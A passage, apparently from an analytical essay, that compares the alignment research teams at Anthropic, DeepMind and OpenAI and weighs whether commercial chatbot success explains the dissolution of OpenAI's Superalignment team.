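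Other differences could explain why two of the teams survived. Anthropic's founders started the company to combine safety research with building large models. DeepMind belongs to Google, which had a profitable business long before chatbots. OpenAI went through a board crisis in November 2023. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from those of commercial success. Much of the evidence about Anthropic and DeepMind comes from their own staff, who have reason to present their teams favorably. No one has resigned from either team and publicly described how much computing power it receives, as Leike did when he left OpenAI.

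The comparison shows that selling a chatbot trained with human feedback doesn't inevitably end a separate long-horizon team. All three companies gave post-training to other teams, so that division of labor can't by itself make a company dissolve its long-horizon team, which makes it a less convincing explanation of Superalignment's end. Having a separate team also doesn't necessarily keep researchers away from product work, since DeepMind's team stayed separate but still moved closer to Gemini.
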